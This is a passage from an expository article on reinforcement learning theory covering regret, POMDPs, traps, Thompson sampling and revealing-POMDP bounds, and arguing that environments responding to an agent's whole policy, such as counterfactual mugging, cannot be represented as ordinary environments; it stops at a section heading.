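# Learning with low regret when the environment responds to the agent's policy

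## Agents, hidden states and regret

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that studies how an agent can learn by trial and error to act well in an unfamiliar environment. In each round, the agent acts and the environment returns an observation and a reward. Theorists judge a learning algorithm largely by its regret, the reward the agent forgoes compared with some better way of acting. For many classes of environments, they have proved that particular algorithms keep regret low, meaning that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

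Most of these proofs assume that what happens next can depend on what the agent has done so far, but not on what it would have done in situations that never arose. This assumption fails when the environment contains a good predictor of the agent. For example, in counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment from decision theory, a predictor rewards the agent after one outcome of a coin toss only if the agent would have handed over money after the other outcome. Stating the assumption precisely requires a few standard definitions.

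### Histories, policies and environments

At each time step, the agent chooses an action from a finite set, then receives an observation from another finite set and a numerical reward. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, a primer for a theory of learning whose hypotheses are sets of probability distributions, gives the example of a bird choosing among three levers. After each press, either seeds fall from a feeder or nothing happens. The levers are the actions, "seeds" and "no seeds" are the observations, and the reward can be 1 for seeds and 0 for none.

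A history is the sequence of actions and observations so far, h = a₁o₁a₂o₂…aₜoₜ, and is empty at the start. A policy π gives an action, or a probability distribution over actions, for every possible history; π(a | h) is the probability of action a after history h. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats an agent and its policy as the same thing. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (2023) points out that defining an agent this way leaves out the mechanism that chooses the actions.

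A policy covers far more situations than an agent meets in a single run. Suppose there are two actions and two observations, and the agent acts three times. It may have to act after the empty history, any of 4 one-step histories, or any of 16 two-step histories. A deterministic policy therefore fixes 21 choices, and there are 2²¹ such policies, about two million. A single run passes through only three of the 21 histories, so the other 18 choices describe what the agent would have done in histories that did not occur.

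An ordinary environment is a rule e that gives the probability e(o | h, a) of each next observation o from the history h and the current action a. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) and *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) both start from this definition, which is very general: the rule may take account of anything in the past. Together, a policy and an ordinary environment determine how probable each history is:

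P(a₁o₁…aₜoₜ) = π(a₁ | h₀) · e(o₁ | h₀, a₁) · … · π(aₜ | hₜ₋₁) · e(oₜ | hₜ₋₁, aₜ),

where hₖ is the history after k steps. If the bird tosses a fair coin between levers 1 and 2, and lever 1 releases seeds with probability 0.8, then the history "lever 1, no seeds" has probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

The policy appears in this product only through the factors π(a | h). If two agents have the same history and now choose the same action, the environment's factor is the same for both, no matter how differently they would have behaved at the 18 histories that did not occur. A predictor of the agent can violate this assumption.

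### Horizons, episodes and discounting

The horizon is the number of time steps over which the agent's rewards count. With a finite horizon, the agent maximises the expected sum of its rewards up to the last step. If the process then restarts, as in repeated games of Go, each run is called an episode.

With an infinite horizon the sum of rewards may diverge. The usual remedy is to discount the reward t steps ahead by multiplying it by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, interpret the discounted sum as the expected total reward when the run has a chance of 1 − γ of ending at each step. At γ = 0.9, everything after the first 44 steps carries less than one per cent of the total weight. An agent with γ closer to 1 gives more weight to distant rewards, so it can spend more time on learning.

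### Markov decision processes, with and without hidden states

In a Markov decision process, or MDP, the agent sees the state of the world. A transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a moves the world from state s to state s′, and a reward function gives the expected reward for each action in each state. The probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action, which is called the Markov property. The simplest case is the multi-armed bandit, an MDP with a single state, in which each action ("arm") gives a reward drawn from its own fixed distribution. A bird choosing between levers faces a bandit if the chance of getting seeds from each lever never changes.

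A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, has the same states and transitions, but the agent does not see the state. It receives an observation o with probability O(s′, a, o), which depends on the action and on the state in which the agent has landed. To act well the agent needs memory. It can keep a belief state b, a probability distribution over the hidden states, and revise it by Bayes' rule after each step:

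b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b).

The sum applies the transition probabilities to the old belief, the factor O weights each state by how likely the observation is in that state, and the divisor makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. The two hidden states are tiger left and tiger right. The agent receives a reward of 10 for opening the prize door, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening. Listening does not move the tiger, and the agent hears it on the correct side with probability 0.85.

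Suppose the agent begins with a belief of 0.5 in each state, listens, and hears the tiger on the left. The weight for "tiger left" is 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 and the weight for "tiger right" is 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075. They add up to 0.5, so the new belief in "tiger left" is 0.425 ÷ 0.5 = 0.85. Opening the right-hand door now has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, which is worse than the reward of −1 for listening again. If the second sound also comes from the left, the weights are 0.7225 and 0.0225, and the belief rises to 0.7225 ÷ 0.745, or about 0.97. The expected reward for opening the right-hand door is then about 6.7. If the second sound comes from the right instead, the two sounds cancel out and the belief returns to 0.5.

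### From a POMDP to an ordinary environment

The divisors in that calculation have a meaning of their own. Before the first sound, the probability of hearing the tiger on the left was 0.5; after one sound from the left, the probability of another was 0.745. These are probabilities of an observation given a history and an action, which is all that an ordinary environment consists of. In general, let b be the belief after history h, and set

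e(o | h, a) = Σₛ′ O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s).

Every POMDP induces an ordinary environment in this way because b depends only on the history, not on the policy that led there. The joint probability of a history and a path through the hidden states is a product of transition probabilities, observation probabilities and the policy's factors π(a | h). The policy's factors don't depend on the hidden states, so for a fixed history their product is the same on every path. It therefore cancels when Bayes' rule divides by the total over all paths. For example, two agents who have listened twice and heard the same sounds should hold the same belief about the tiger, even if one of them would have opened a door after different sounds.

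Conversely, any ordinary environment can be written as a POMDP if the number of states may be infinite. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, does this by taking the set of all histories as the set of states. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* uses the same construction to turn any ordinary environment into an MDP, since the agent always knows its own history. However, no state ever recurs under this construction, so an algorithm that needs to return to the same state many times can't learn.

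Environments of this general kind are often called "non-Markov", meaning that the last observation and the action do not suffice to predict the next observation. The tiger problem is an example. After the sounds left, left, the probability that the next one comes from the left is about 0.83, but after right, left, it is 0.5, even though the last observation is the same. The whole history does suffice, so a longer memory solves this problem. It does not help when the environment depends on the agent's policy, which is a stronger departure from the Markov property. Even the complete history and the current action then do not determine the probabilities, because they also vary with what the agent would do in other situations.

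### Regret

An agent that does not know its environment will make mistakes while it learns, and regret is their total cost. Leike defines the regret of a policy π in an environment μ over m steps as

Rₘ(π, μ) = max over π′ of (expected total reward of π′ in μ) − (expected total reward of π in μ).

Regret is measured against the best policy for the true environment μ, which someone who knew μ from the start could pick. Regret in this sense is never negative, and it counts all m steps without discounting.

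Suppose a bandit has two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and otherwise give nothing. Over m rounds, the best policy always pulls the better arm and has an expected total reward of 0.6m. A policy that always pulls the worse arm has an expected total of 0.4m, so its regret is 0.2m. This regret grows linearly because the agent never improves and loses an average of 0.2 per round. A good learning algorithm samples both arms, detects the difference and then pulls the worse arm less and less often. The table compares the bad policy's regret with √(2m), an example of square-root growth.

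| Rounds | Regret of always pulling the worse arm | Per round | √(2m) | Per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0.2 | 14 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.2 | 141 | 0.014 |
| 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 0.2 | 1,414 | 0.0014 |

Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds m, so that regret per round tends to zero. The square root of m is a natural benchmark. If two arms differ by a gap Δ, the agent needs on the order of 1/Δ² pulls to tell them apart. Each pull of the worse arm adds Δ to the regret, so finding the better arm adds about 1/Δ. An agent that never finds it loses at most Δm. These two amounts are equal when Δ is about 1/√m, and both are then about √m. Regret is lower when the gap is wider, because the agent detects it sooner, or narrower, because each wrong pull loses less. Leike reports the corresponding lower bound, which is that no algorithm can guarantee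 regret of a smaller order than √(km) over all bandits with k arms.

That bound concerns the worst case for each algorithm, so regret on a particular bandit can be much lower. In one of Leike's examples, the arms have mean rewards of 0 and 1, and the policy pulls the worse arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. After 10,000 steps its regret is 14. The policy pulls the worse arm infinitely often, but its regret is still sublinear because those pulls become rarer over time.

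Similar guarantees exist for MDPs. For an MDP with S states and A actions, Leike cites a bound by Auer and colleagues on the regret over m steps, which grows like dS√(Am) up to logarithmic factors. The diameter d is roughly the number of steps it takes to travel between any two states. The bound is informative only if the agent can always return to states it has left.

### Learnability and realizability

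An agent that knows its environment can get low regret by following the best policy for it. If the environment could be either the bandit above or a copy with the arms swapped, "always pull arm 1" has zero regret in the first and 0.2m in the second. The learning problem is to find a single algorithm that does well in both without being told which it faces. A class of environments is learnable if some algorithm has sublinear regret in every member of the class. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* gives a discounted version of this definition, which allows a separate policy for each γ and requires normalised regret to tend to zero in every environment of the class as γ approaches 1. The two-armed bandits form a learnable class, but the class of all ordinary environments is not learnable because some of them contain traps, which are mistakes that no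 later action can recover from.

A guarantee of this kind covers only the environments in the class. Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses. Leike regards this as weak when the class is large enough, for example when it contains every computable environment. With a narrow class, the assumption can fail badly. Suppose each of the bird's levers always releases seeds unless it was also the last lever pressed, in which case the chance is one half. The best policy switches levers at every step and gets seeds every time. In a bandit, some fixed lever is always optimal, so under a bandit hypothesis switching is never better than staying with that lever. A bird that settles on one lever misses half a reward per round on average, however accurately it has estimated that lever's payout.

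Enlarging the class to include environments that remember the last lever easily fixes this failure. But an environment that responds to the agent's policy lies outside even the class of all ordinary environments, so no enlargement within that class can include it. The comparison in the definition of regret also needs re-examining, because the environment might have behaved differently from the first step under a different policy. Can a learning algorithm still guarantee low regret when the environment responds to the agent's whole policy, and if so, under which assumptions and relative to what?

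## Learning when the whole history matters

Long memory makes learning harder, but it does not rule it out. The class of all ordinary environments is unlearnable because of its traps.

### Traps

Two small environments are enough to prove this. The agent has two actions, left and right, and only its first action affects the rewards. In environment A, every reward is 1 if the first action was left and 0 if it was right. Environment B reverses these rewards. An agent that knows which environment it is in can get a total reward of m over m steps.

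Suppose a learning algorithm starts with left with probability p. The agent has observed nothing before its first action, so p is the same in both environments. Its regret is (1 − p)m in A and pm in B. These add up to m, so for every algorithm and every m, the regret is at least m/2 in one of the two environments. The first reward reveals which environment the agent is in, but its later actions cannot change the rewards.

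Every class that contains both A and B is therefore unlearnable, including the class of all ordinary environments and the smaller class of all computable ones. Realizability does not help, because an agent whose only hypotheses are A and B faces the same choice. Memory is not the obstacle either, since both environments depend on a single past action. Leike proves a related result that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does better in one environment without doing worse in another. Pareto optimality therefore can't distinguish a good learner from a bad one.

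### Environments that allow recovery

In *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, Ryabko and Hutter (2008) looked for conditions that exclude traps without limiting the environment's memory. They call an environment recoverable if, after any finite history, some policy still achieves the best long-run average reward. Environment A is not recoverable because an agent whose first action is right can never raise its average above 0.

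Recoverability alone gives only a weak guarantee. For any countable class of recoverable environments, Ryabko and Hutter construct a single policy whose average reward comes arbitrarily close to the best possible value infinitely often in every environment of the class. Between those times, the average may drop again. To make the average converge, they require recovery to be fast. An agent that takes k arbitrary actions and only then learns the true environment must be able to catch up with an agent that acted optimally from the start, except for a loss that grows more slowly than k. They call such environments value-stable.

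For example, suppose each correct action earns a reward of 1 and each wrong action adds one later step without reward. After 10,000 wrong actions, the agent must go 10,000 steps without reward and can then earn 1 at every step. This environment is recoverable, since the long-run average can still reach 1, but it is not value-stable. It would be value-stable if k wrong actions added only √k steps without reward, so that 10,000 wrong actions added 100. The difference matters because a learner has to keep testing rival hypotheses. If catching up after k steps can lose reward equal to a fixed fraction of k, a single change of hypothesis can lower the average by a fixed amount, however late it comes.

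Ryabko and Hutter prove that for any countable class of value-stable environments, one policy achieves the best long-run average reward in all of them. In the simpler deterministic case, the agent adopts the first hypothesis on its list that fits the history. It acts optimally for that hypothesis until its average reward is close to the predicted value. Then it picks another hypothesis under which a higher average is possible, and acts optimally for that one until it gets close to the higher value or finds a contradiction. It alternates between the two with ever smaller tolerances until the history contradicts one of them. Because the true environment is on the list, the agent adopts it, or an equally good hypothesis, after finitely many changes.

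This theorem applies to any MDP in which the agent can always return to every state. It also covers value-stable environments, constructed by Ryabko and Hutter, that no POMDP with finitely many states can reproduce. The main restriction is that the class of environments must be countable, meaning that its members can be put in a list. The class of all value-stable environments is uncountable, but any class of computable environments is countable.

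### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which Thompson proposed for bandits in 1933, is a simpler method. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) extended it to any countable class of ordinary environments.

1. The agent assigns a positive prior probability to every environment in the class.
2. It draws one environment ρ at random from its current probabilities.
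3. It follows the optimal policy for ρ for one effective horizon, the number of steps that carry all but a small fraction ε of the remaining discount weight (44 steps for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01).
4. It updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule on the whole history, lowers ε and returns to step 2.

For example, an agent might face either a bandit whose arms give rewards with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 or its mirror image, with a prior of 0.5 on each. Each reward from arm 1 multiplies the odds that arm 1 is the better arm by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. Once arm 1 has given ten more rewards than failures, the odds are about 58 to 1. The agent then draws the wrong bandit with a probability of about 1.7 per cent, so it explores less as the evidence accumulates.

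The agent follows each sampled policy for a whole horizon because some rewards come only after a sustained plan. If it sampled a new environment at every step, it might begin such a plan many times without finishing it.

Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean. This means that, in every environment of the class, the expected gap between the discounted reward the agent can expect from time t on and the most that any policy could expect from the same history tends to zero as t grows.

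The central step of the proof is short. Let μ be the true environment and ρ the sampled one, let p and q be their optimal policies, and write V(μ, q) for the value of policy q in environment μ. Over time, the agent's predictions become accurate for the policies that it has a real chance of following. Both p and q are among them, since the agent may draw either environment. With high probability, μ and ρ therefore nearly agree on what p and q achieve, up to some small error δ, and

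V(μ, p) ≤ V(ρ, p) + δ ≤ V(ρ, q) + δ ≤ V(μ, q) + 2δ.

The middle inequality holds because q is optimal for ρ. The sampled policy q is therefore within 2δ of the best policy for the true environment, even if ρ is a different environment. The agent only needs to find an environment that it can't tell apart from the true one while acting well.

Convergence in mean still allows occasional mistakes forever. In one example from Leike and colleagues, a safe action gives a reward of 1/2 at every step. The class also contains, for each k, an environment in which taking a risky action twice in a row leads to higher rewards from step k on. If this path never leads to higher rewards in the true environment, the agent can rule out any particular k by trying the path, but infinitely many later values remain. It therefore tries the path infinitely often, and with γ = 0.9 it loses at least 0.045 in value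 each time it continues down the path instead of turning back. The gap in value tends to zero in mean because these attempts become rarer.

### From asymptotic optimality to regret

Asymptotic optimality concerns only future reward from the history the agent has reached, whereas regret also includes what the agent has already lost. In environments A and B, every policy is asymptotically optimal because all policies have the same value after the first step, but Thompson sampling with equal priors has an expected regret of m/2 in each. Leike and colleagues point out that an asymptotically optimal agent even has to explore traps, since a trap might contain a large reward.

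Low regret doesn't imply asymptotic optimality either. A bandit policy that pulls the worse arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has sublinear regret, but at each of those steps its discounted value is at least 1 − γ below the optimum, so the gap doesn't converge to zero.

To get from asymptotic optimality to sublinear regret, Leike and colleagues assume a different form of recoverability, based on discounted values. Let V*(h) be the best discounted value after history h, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For any policy, the loss at time t is the difference between the expected V*(h) if the agent has acted optimally so far and the expected V*(h) if it has followed that policy instead. An environment satisfies the assumption if the largest such difference over all policies tends to zero as t grows. In a bandit the difference is always zero, because past pulls do not affect later rewards. In environment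 A the largest difference is always 1.

Whether this assumption holds depends heavily on the discounting. For example, a machine might pay 1 per step but need one step without reward to restart after a wrong action. With γ = 0.9, a restart lowers the value by 0.1 whenever it happens, so the difference never vanishes and the assumption fails. The horizon has to grow for such delays to become negligible. Leike and colleagues suggest giving step t the weight e^(−√t)/√t. One step then makes up about 1/(2√t) of the remaining weight, which is 0.005 at step 10,000 and tends to zero.

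However, the horizon must not grow too fast, or the agent could keep spending a fixed share of its time on exploration. Leike and colleagues therefore require that it grows more slowly than t, and that the discount weights are positive and never increase. Under these conditions, Thompson sampling has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment of the class. With the suggested discounting, the horizon that contains 99 per cent of the remaining weight grows from about 940 steps at step 10,000 to about 9,200 steps at step 1,000,000, but falls from 9 per cent of the elapsed time to under 1 per cent.

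This theorem gives no rate. Regret of √m is sublinear, but so is regret of m/ln m, which is still about 72,000 after a million steps, or 0.07 per step. The theorem also allows regret per step to fall even more slowly. Leike and colleagues think concrete rates are probably impossible for classes this large.

Another of their examples shows how much reward an agent can lose in the early phase. There are n bandits, each with n + 1 arms. Arm 1 always gives a reward of 1 − ε, one other arm gives 1, and the rest give nothing; the bandits differ only in which arm gives 1. Thompson sampling tries about half of the arms before it finds the best one. With n = 1,000, its regret by then is about 500, even if each trial takes only one round. An agent that maximises its expected discounted reward under a uniform prior stays with arm 1 if ε is small enough. With ε = 0.001, it loses only 1 over the first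 1,000 rounds, but it never finds the best arm, so its regret grows linearly and reaches 500 after 500,000 rounds.

### An agent without a model of its environment

Thompson sampling is model-based because the agent keeps probabilities over environments and plans within the one it has drawn. Many practical algorithms are model-free and learn directly how much reward follows each action. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the first proof of asymptotic ε-optimality for a model-free agent in general environments. The agent is called AIQI, short for Universal AI with Q-Induction.

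AIQI predicts its return, which is its discounted reward over the next H steps, rounded down to a multiple of 1/M. It uses a Bayesian mixture of return-predictors, each of which gives a distribution over the return for any history and next action. At each step, AIQI picks a random action with probability τ and otherwise takes the action with the highest predicted return.

The agent knows the return from a given step only H steps later, so it cannot yet learn from the most recent returns. AIQI therefore uses N separate mixtures, with N at least H, and each mixture handles every Nth step. By the time a mixture makes its next prediction, the return it last predicted is complete.

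The theorem assumes finite sets of actions, observations and rewards, with rewards between 0 and 1. For a discount factor γ and a tolerance ε, Kim and Lee then require:

- an exploration rate τ above zero and at most ε(1 − γ)/10;
- at least M = 10/(ε(1 − γ)) levels for the rounded return;
- a horizon H beyond which at most ε(1 − γ)/10 of the discount weight remains;
- a period N of at least H plus the number of steps after which γ raised to that number falls to ε/5;
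- a grain of truth, which here means that every mixture includes the true distribution of returns under AIQI's own policy.

For example, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, τ can be at most 0.001, M must be at least 1,000, H is 66 and N must be at least 104. The grain-of-truth assumption is the demanding one, because AIQI's policy depends on the same mixtures that must include the policy's consequences.

Under these assumptions, the gap between AIQI's value and the best possible value eventually stays within ε, with probability 1. This is stronger than the result for Thompson sampling, which holds only in mean, but weaker in that the gap need not vanish. The proof does not need recoverability, for the same reason that every policy is asymptotically optimal in environments A and B.

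The theorem does not provide a regret bound, and AIQI's regret is linear even in simple bandits. With τ = 0.001 and two arms that give a reward with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, random exploration alone makes the agent pull the worse arm at least once every 2,000 rounds on average, so it loses an average of at least 0.0001 per round forever.

AIQI's guarantee also depends on the agent learning from its own behaviour. If another policy generates the history, AIQI learns the returns that follow each action under that policy, and these can be higher for the wrong action. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can then fail to become even ε-optimal in a class where some other agent would succeed.

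### POMDPs and the combination lock

Regret rates become possible for POMDPs with finitely many states, actions and observations. If the process also restarts after every H steps, a mistake can spoil at most one episode, so traps are no longer an obstacle. The agent may still need a very large number of episodes, because the hidden state can make it impossible to tell which action was the mistake.

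A combination lock shows why learning can take so many episodes when the whole history matters. The agent enters six digits, one per step, and only at the end receives a reward, which is 1 if all six were correct and 0 otherwise. The hidden state is "good" as long as every digit so far has been correct and "bad" from the first wrong digit on, and both states produce the same observations until the last step. A failed attempt therefore rules out just one of the 10⁶ combinations. The agent needs 500,000 episodes to open the lock with a probability of one half, and 500 billion if the combination has twelve digits.

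The problem is hard only because the agent can't see the state. If it could, it would know after each digit whether that digit was correct, and it could find the combination one digit at a time, with at most nine failures for each, or 54 in total.

*When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) uses this construction to explain a lower bound by Krishnamurthy and others. With A actions and episodes of H steps, any algorithm needs exponentially many episodes in H in the worst case. Regret can still be sublinear. An agent that tries every six-digit combination once loses less than a million in total, so its average regret tends to zero. But it earns almost nothing in its first few hundred thousand episodes, and a guarantee without a rate does not distinguish it from an agent that learns quickly.

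### When observations reveal the state

Liu and colleagues exclude such cases with a condition they call weakly revealing. It concerns the matrix of observation probabilities, which has one column for each hidden state. Counting one singular value per state, the smallest must be at least some α > 0. Roughly, α measures how much of a difference between two beliefs about the state remains visible in the observations.

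In a version of the tiger problem where the agent hears a sound at every step, the columns are (0.85, 0.15) and (0.15, 0.85), and the smallest singular value is 0.7. If two beliefs about the tiger's position differ by 0.1, the resulting probabilities of a sound from the left differ by 0.07. If the agent heard the tiger on the correct side only 51% of the time, the smallest singular value would be 0.02. For the combination lock, it is 0 because the two columns are identical before the last step.

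The condition can fail even when every state has different observation probabilities. Suppose there are three states and two possible observations, and the first observation has probability 1, 0.5 and 0 in the three states. The condition fails because an even mixture of the first and third states gives the same observation probabilities as the second state. It also fails whenever there are more states than observations.

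For weakly revealing POMDPs, Liu and colleagues propose an algorithm called optimistic maximum likelihood estimation. The agent keeps a set of POMDPs that fit the data almost as well as the best-fitting one. Before each episode, it picks the POMDP from this set and the policy that together give the highest expected reward. It follows that policy for one episode, adds the result to its data, and removes the POMDPs that no longer fit. Either the policy earns about as much as the chosen POMDP predicts, in which case regret is low, or it produces evidence against that POMDP.

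With high probability, the regret after T episodes is at most √T times a polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and observations, the episode length, 1/α and log T. The √T growth rate is the best possible. Liu and colleagues show that some dependence on 1/α is also unavoidable by constructing POMDPs in which every algorithm needs on the order of 1/(αH) episodes, unless trying all action sequences takes fewer.

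These bounds concern the amount of experience, not computation. Finding the optimal policy is PSPACE-complete even when the POMDP is known, so there is probably no efficient general method. The algorithm has to search over policies and models at once.

Several observations in a row may reveal enough when a single one does not. The multi-step version of the condition applies the same test to sequences of k observations and the k − 1 actions between them, so it also allows for more states than observations. Liu and colleagues obtain regret of order T^(2/3) in this case by separating exploration from exploitation. Ignoring constants, N episodes of exploration add at most N to the regret and produce a policy that loses about 1/√N per episode. The total over T episodes is about N + T/√N, and the two terms are equal when N = T^(2/3). For a million episodes, that means 10,000 episodes of exploration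 and a regret of about 20,000, compared with 1,000 for square-root growth.

*Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proves that this gap is real. In the multi-step case, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T^(2/3) and is polynomial in the other parameters. A likely reason is that the multi-step condition involves the agent's actions, and the actions that reveal the state need not be the ones that earn rewards.

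Russo, Metelli and Restelli (2025), in *Achieving Õ(√T) Regret in Average-Reward POMDPs with Known Observation Models*, prove regret of order √(T log T) over T steps against the optimal policy, in a single run that never restarts. Earlier bounds for this setting were either of order T^(2/3) or relative to a restricted set of policies.

Their assumptions are much stronger than those for episodic learning. The agent knows the observation probabilities in advance, every action weakly reveals the state, and the agent has an oracle that solves the planning problem. Every action must also be able to move the world from any state to any other in one step. This excludes traps, but also the original tiger problem, where listening leaves the tiger in its place.

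*Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) considers POMDPs in which the agent can choose to measure the hidden state. The paper proves that these POMDPs satisfy the two-step condition with α = 1 if the episodes are finite and the reward depends only on the observed part of the state. A polynomial number of episodes is then enough to find a nearly optimal policy. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) replaces the fixed POMDP with a game against an adversary that adapts to the learner, which requires a different definition of regret.

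## Why a partially observable Markov model cannot represent counterfactual mugging

An ordinary environment responds only to what the agent has done, no matter how long the environment's memory is, while a predictor can also respond to what the agent would do. Two thought experiments from decision theory show when this difference matters.

### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent faces a transparent box containing 1,000 dollars and an opaque box. It can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars into the opaque box if it expected one-boxing, and nothing if it expected two-boxing. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, reduce the amounts to 1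 and 10, which gives these payoffs:

| | Predictor expects one-boxing | Predictor expects two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | 10 | 0 |
| Agent two-boxes | 11 | 1 |

Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by the outcomes expected given that the agent takes it. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, the expected payoff is 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 for one-boxing and 0.01 × 11 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.1 for two-boxing, so the agent should take one box.

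Causal decision theory evaluates an action by its effects and treats everything the action can't affect as fixed. If the opaque box is already full with probability q, the expected payoff is 10q for one-boxing and 10q + 1 for two-boxing, so the agent should take both boxes.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, trace the two theories' disagreement over Newcomb's problem to how they weight a hidden state s, which here is the content of the opaque box. Both theories average over s, but evidential decision theory weights each state by P(s | a), its probability given the action, while causal decision theory weights it by P(s). Philosophers have not settled which choice is right. In a 2009 survey they cite, 31.4 per cent of 931 respondents favoured two-boxing and 21.3 per cent favoured one-boxing.

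Defenders of two-boxing often reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational agents. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) answer in *Functional Decision Theory* that the predictor rewards a predicted action, no matter how the agent arrives at it.

### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a different problem, presented here with heads and tails swapped. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. After heads, it asks the agent for 100 dollars. After tails, it gives the agent 10,000 dollars if and only if the agent would have paid after heads. The agent trusts the predictor but learns of the arrangement only after the toss.

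The two policies have these expected values:

- Paying: ½ × (−100) + ½ × 10,000 = 4,950 dollars.
- Refusing: ½ × 0 + ½ × 0 = 0 dollars.

Before the toss, paying is the better policy. After heads, the agent loses 100 dollars by paying and gets nothing in return, so causal decision theory favours refusing. Evidential decision theory also favours refusing, because the agent already knows that the coin landed heads. Paying may be evidence that the agent would have received the prize after tails, but it does not make tails any more likely.

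The main argument for paying is that an agent should act on the policy it would have chosen in advance. One reader of Nesov's post argued that if you want to be the sort of person who does X in situation Y, you had better do X when Y arises. Agents who would pay when asked gain 4,950 dollars more on average than agents who would refuse.

The main argument against paying is that this average includes an outcome the agent knows did not occur. The average can persuade only someone who already thinks such outcomes should count. Nesov also rules out easier reasons to pay. The agent will never meet the predictor again, and the coin is deterministic, so no copy of the agent collects the prize in another branch of the universe.

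A symmetric variant somewhat weakens the case for refusing. Suppose that whichever way the coin lands, the predictor asks for 100 dollars and gives the agent 10,000 dollars if it would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays gains 9,900 dollars however the coin lands, and one that always refuses gains nothing. Comparing these amounts doesn't require averaging over an outcome that did not occur. But the variant doesn't settle the dispute, because refusing after heads still saves 100 dollars, whatever the agent would do after tails.

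Another reader objected that a second predictor might reward the opposite policy. Suppose that with probability r, the agent meets a predictor who gives 10,000 dollars to anyone who would refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, and otherwise it faces counterfactual mugging. The expected value is then 4,950(1 − r) dollars for paying and 10,000r dollars for refusing, so paying is better only if r is below about 0.33. Policies still matter here, but the best one depends on which predictors the agent is likely to meet, and the agent might have to learn that from experience.

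Whether or not an agent should pay in a single case, a learner that aims for a high average reward needs a model in which the policy of paying has a value of 4,950 and the policy of refusing has a value of 0.

### Newcombian problems

Both examples belong to the general class of Newcombian problems. Such a problem has a finite horizon H, finite sets of actions and observations, and a reward for every complete history. A policy π deterministically assigns an action to every sequence of fewer than H observations. It does not need past actions as an input, because the policy and the observations determine them.

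The problem itself is a map ν that takes a policy and the observations so far, and returns a probability distribution over the next observation. With a horizon of two, for example, the probability that policy π leads to the observations o₁o₂ is

ν(o₁ | π) · ν(o₂ | π, o₁).

The value of π is its expected reward under these probabilities, and an optimal policy is one with the highest value. The only difference from an ordinary environment is that ν may depend on all of π, including the actions π would choose after observations that did not occur.

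In counterfactual mugging, the agent first waits and sees the coin. After heads it pays or refuses, and after tails it waits again. The second observation is the change in its money. There are two policies, and ν is as follows:

| | Paying policy | Refusing policy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of heads | ½ | ½ |
| Change in money after heads | −100 | 0 |
| Change in money after tails | 10,000 | 0 |

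Every ordinary environment defines a Newcombian problem, since one can fill in the actions that π chooses and then apply the rule e(o | h, a). Conversely, a Newcombian problem ν defines an ordinary environment only if any two policies that choose the same actions along the same sequence of observations, including the current action, get the same distribution over the next observation. This must hold for every sequence that has positive probability under both policies. When it does, the shared distribution can serve as e(o | h, a).

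### The impossibility argument

Counterfactual mugging fails the test. The argument has three premises:

1. In an ordinary environment, the distribution of the next observation depends only on the history and the current action.
2. The paying policy and the refusing policy both reach the history "wait, tails" with probability ½, and both then wait.
3. The paying policy then receives 10,000 dollars, and the refusing policy receives nothing.

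The first two premises imply that there is a single probability q of receiving 10,000 dollars after "wait, tails, wait". The third implies that q is 1 for the paying policy and 0 for the refusing policy. Since q cannot be both, no ordinary environment represents the problem.

Setting q between 0 and 1 does not help. For any q, paying has a value of ½ × (−100) + ½ × 10,000q = 5,000q − 50, and refusing has a value of 5,000q. Refusing is therefore worth 50 dollars more than paying in every such model, whereas in the actual problem it is worth 4,950 dollars less. More data would not correct the error. An agent that always pays receives 10,000 dollars after every tails, so a model with q = 1 predicts its observations perfectly, but refusing still has the higher value in that model.

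Repeating the problem does not let a partially observable Markov model represent it if the predictor still reads the agent's policy in each round. Suppose two policies differ only in how they would answer after heads in round 50. If the coin lands tails in that round, both can have the same history up to that point, but only one receives the prize.

### Why hidden states do not help

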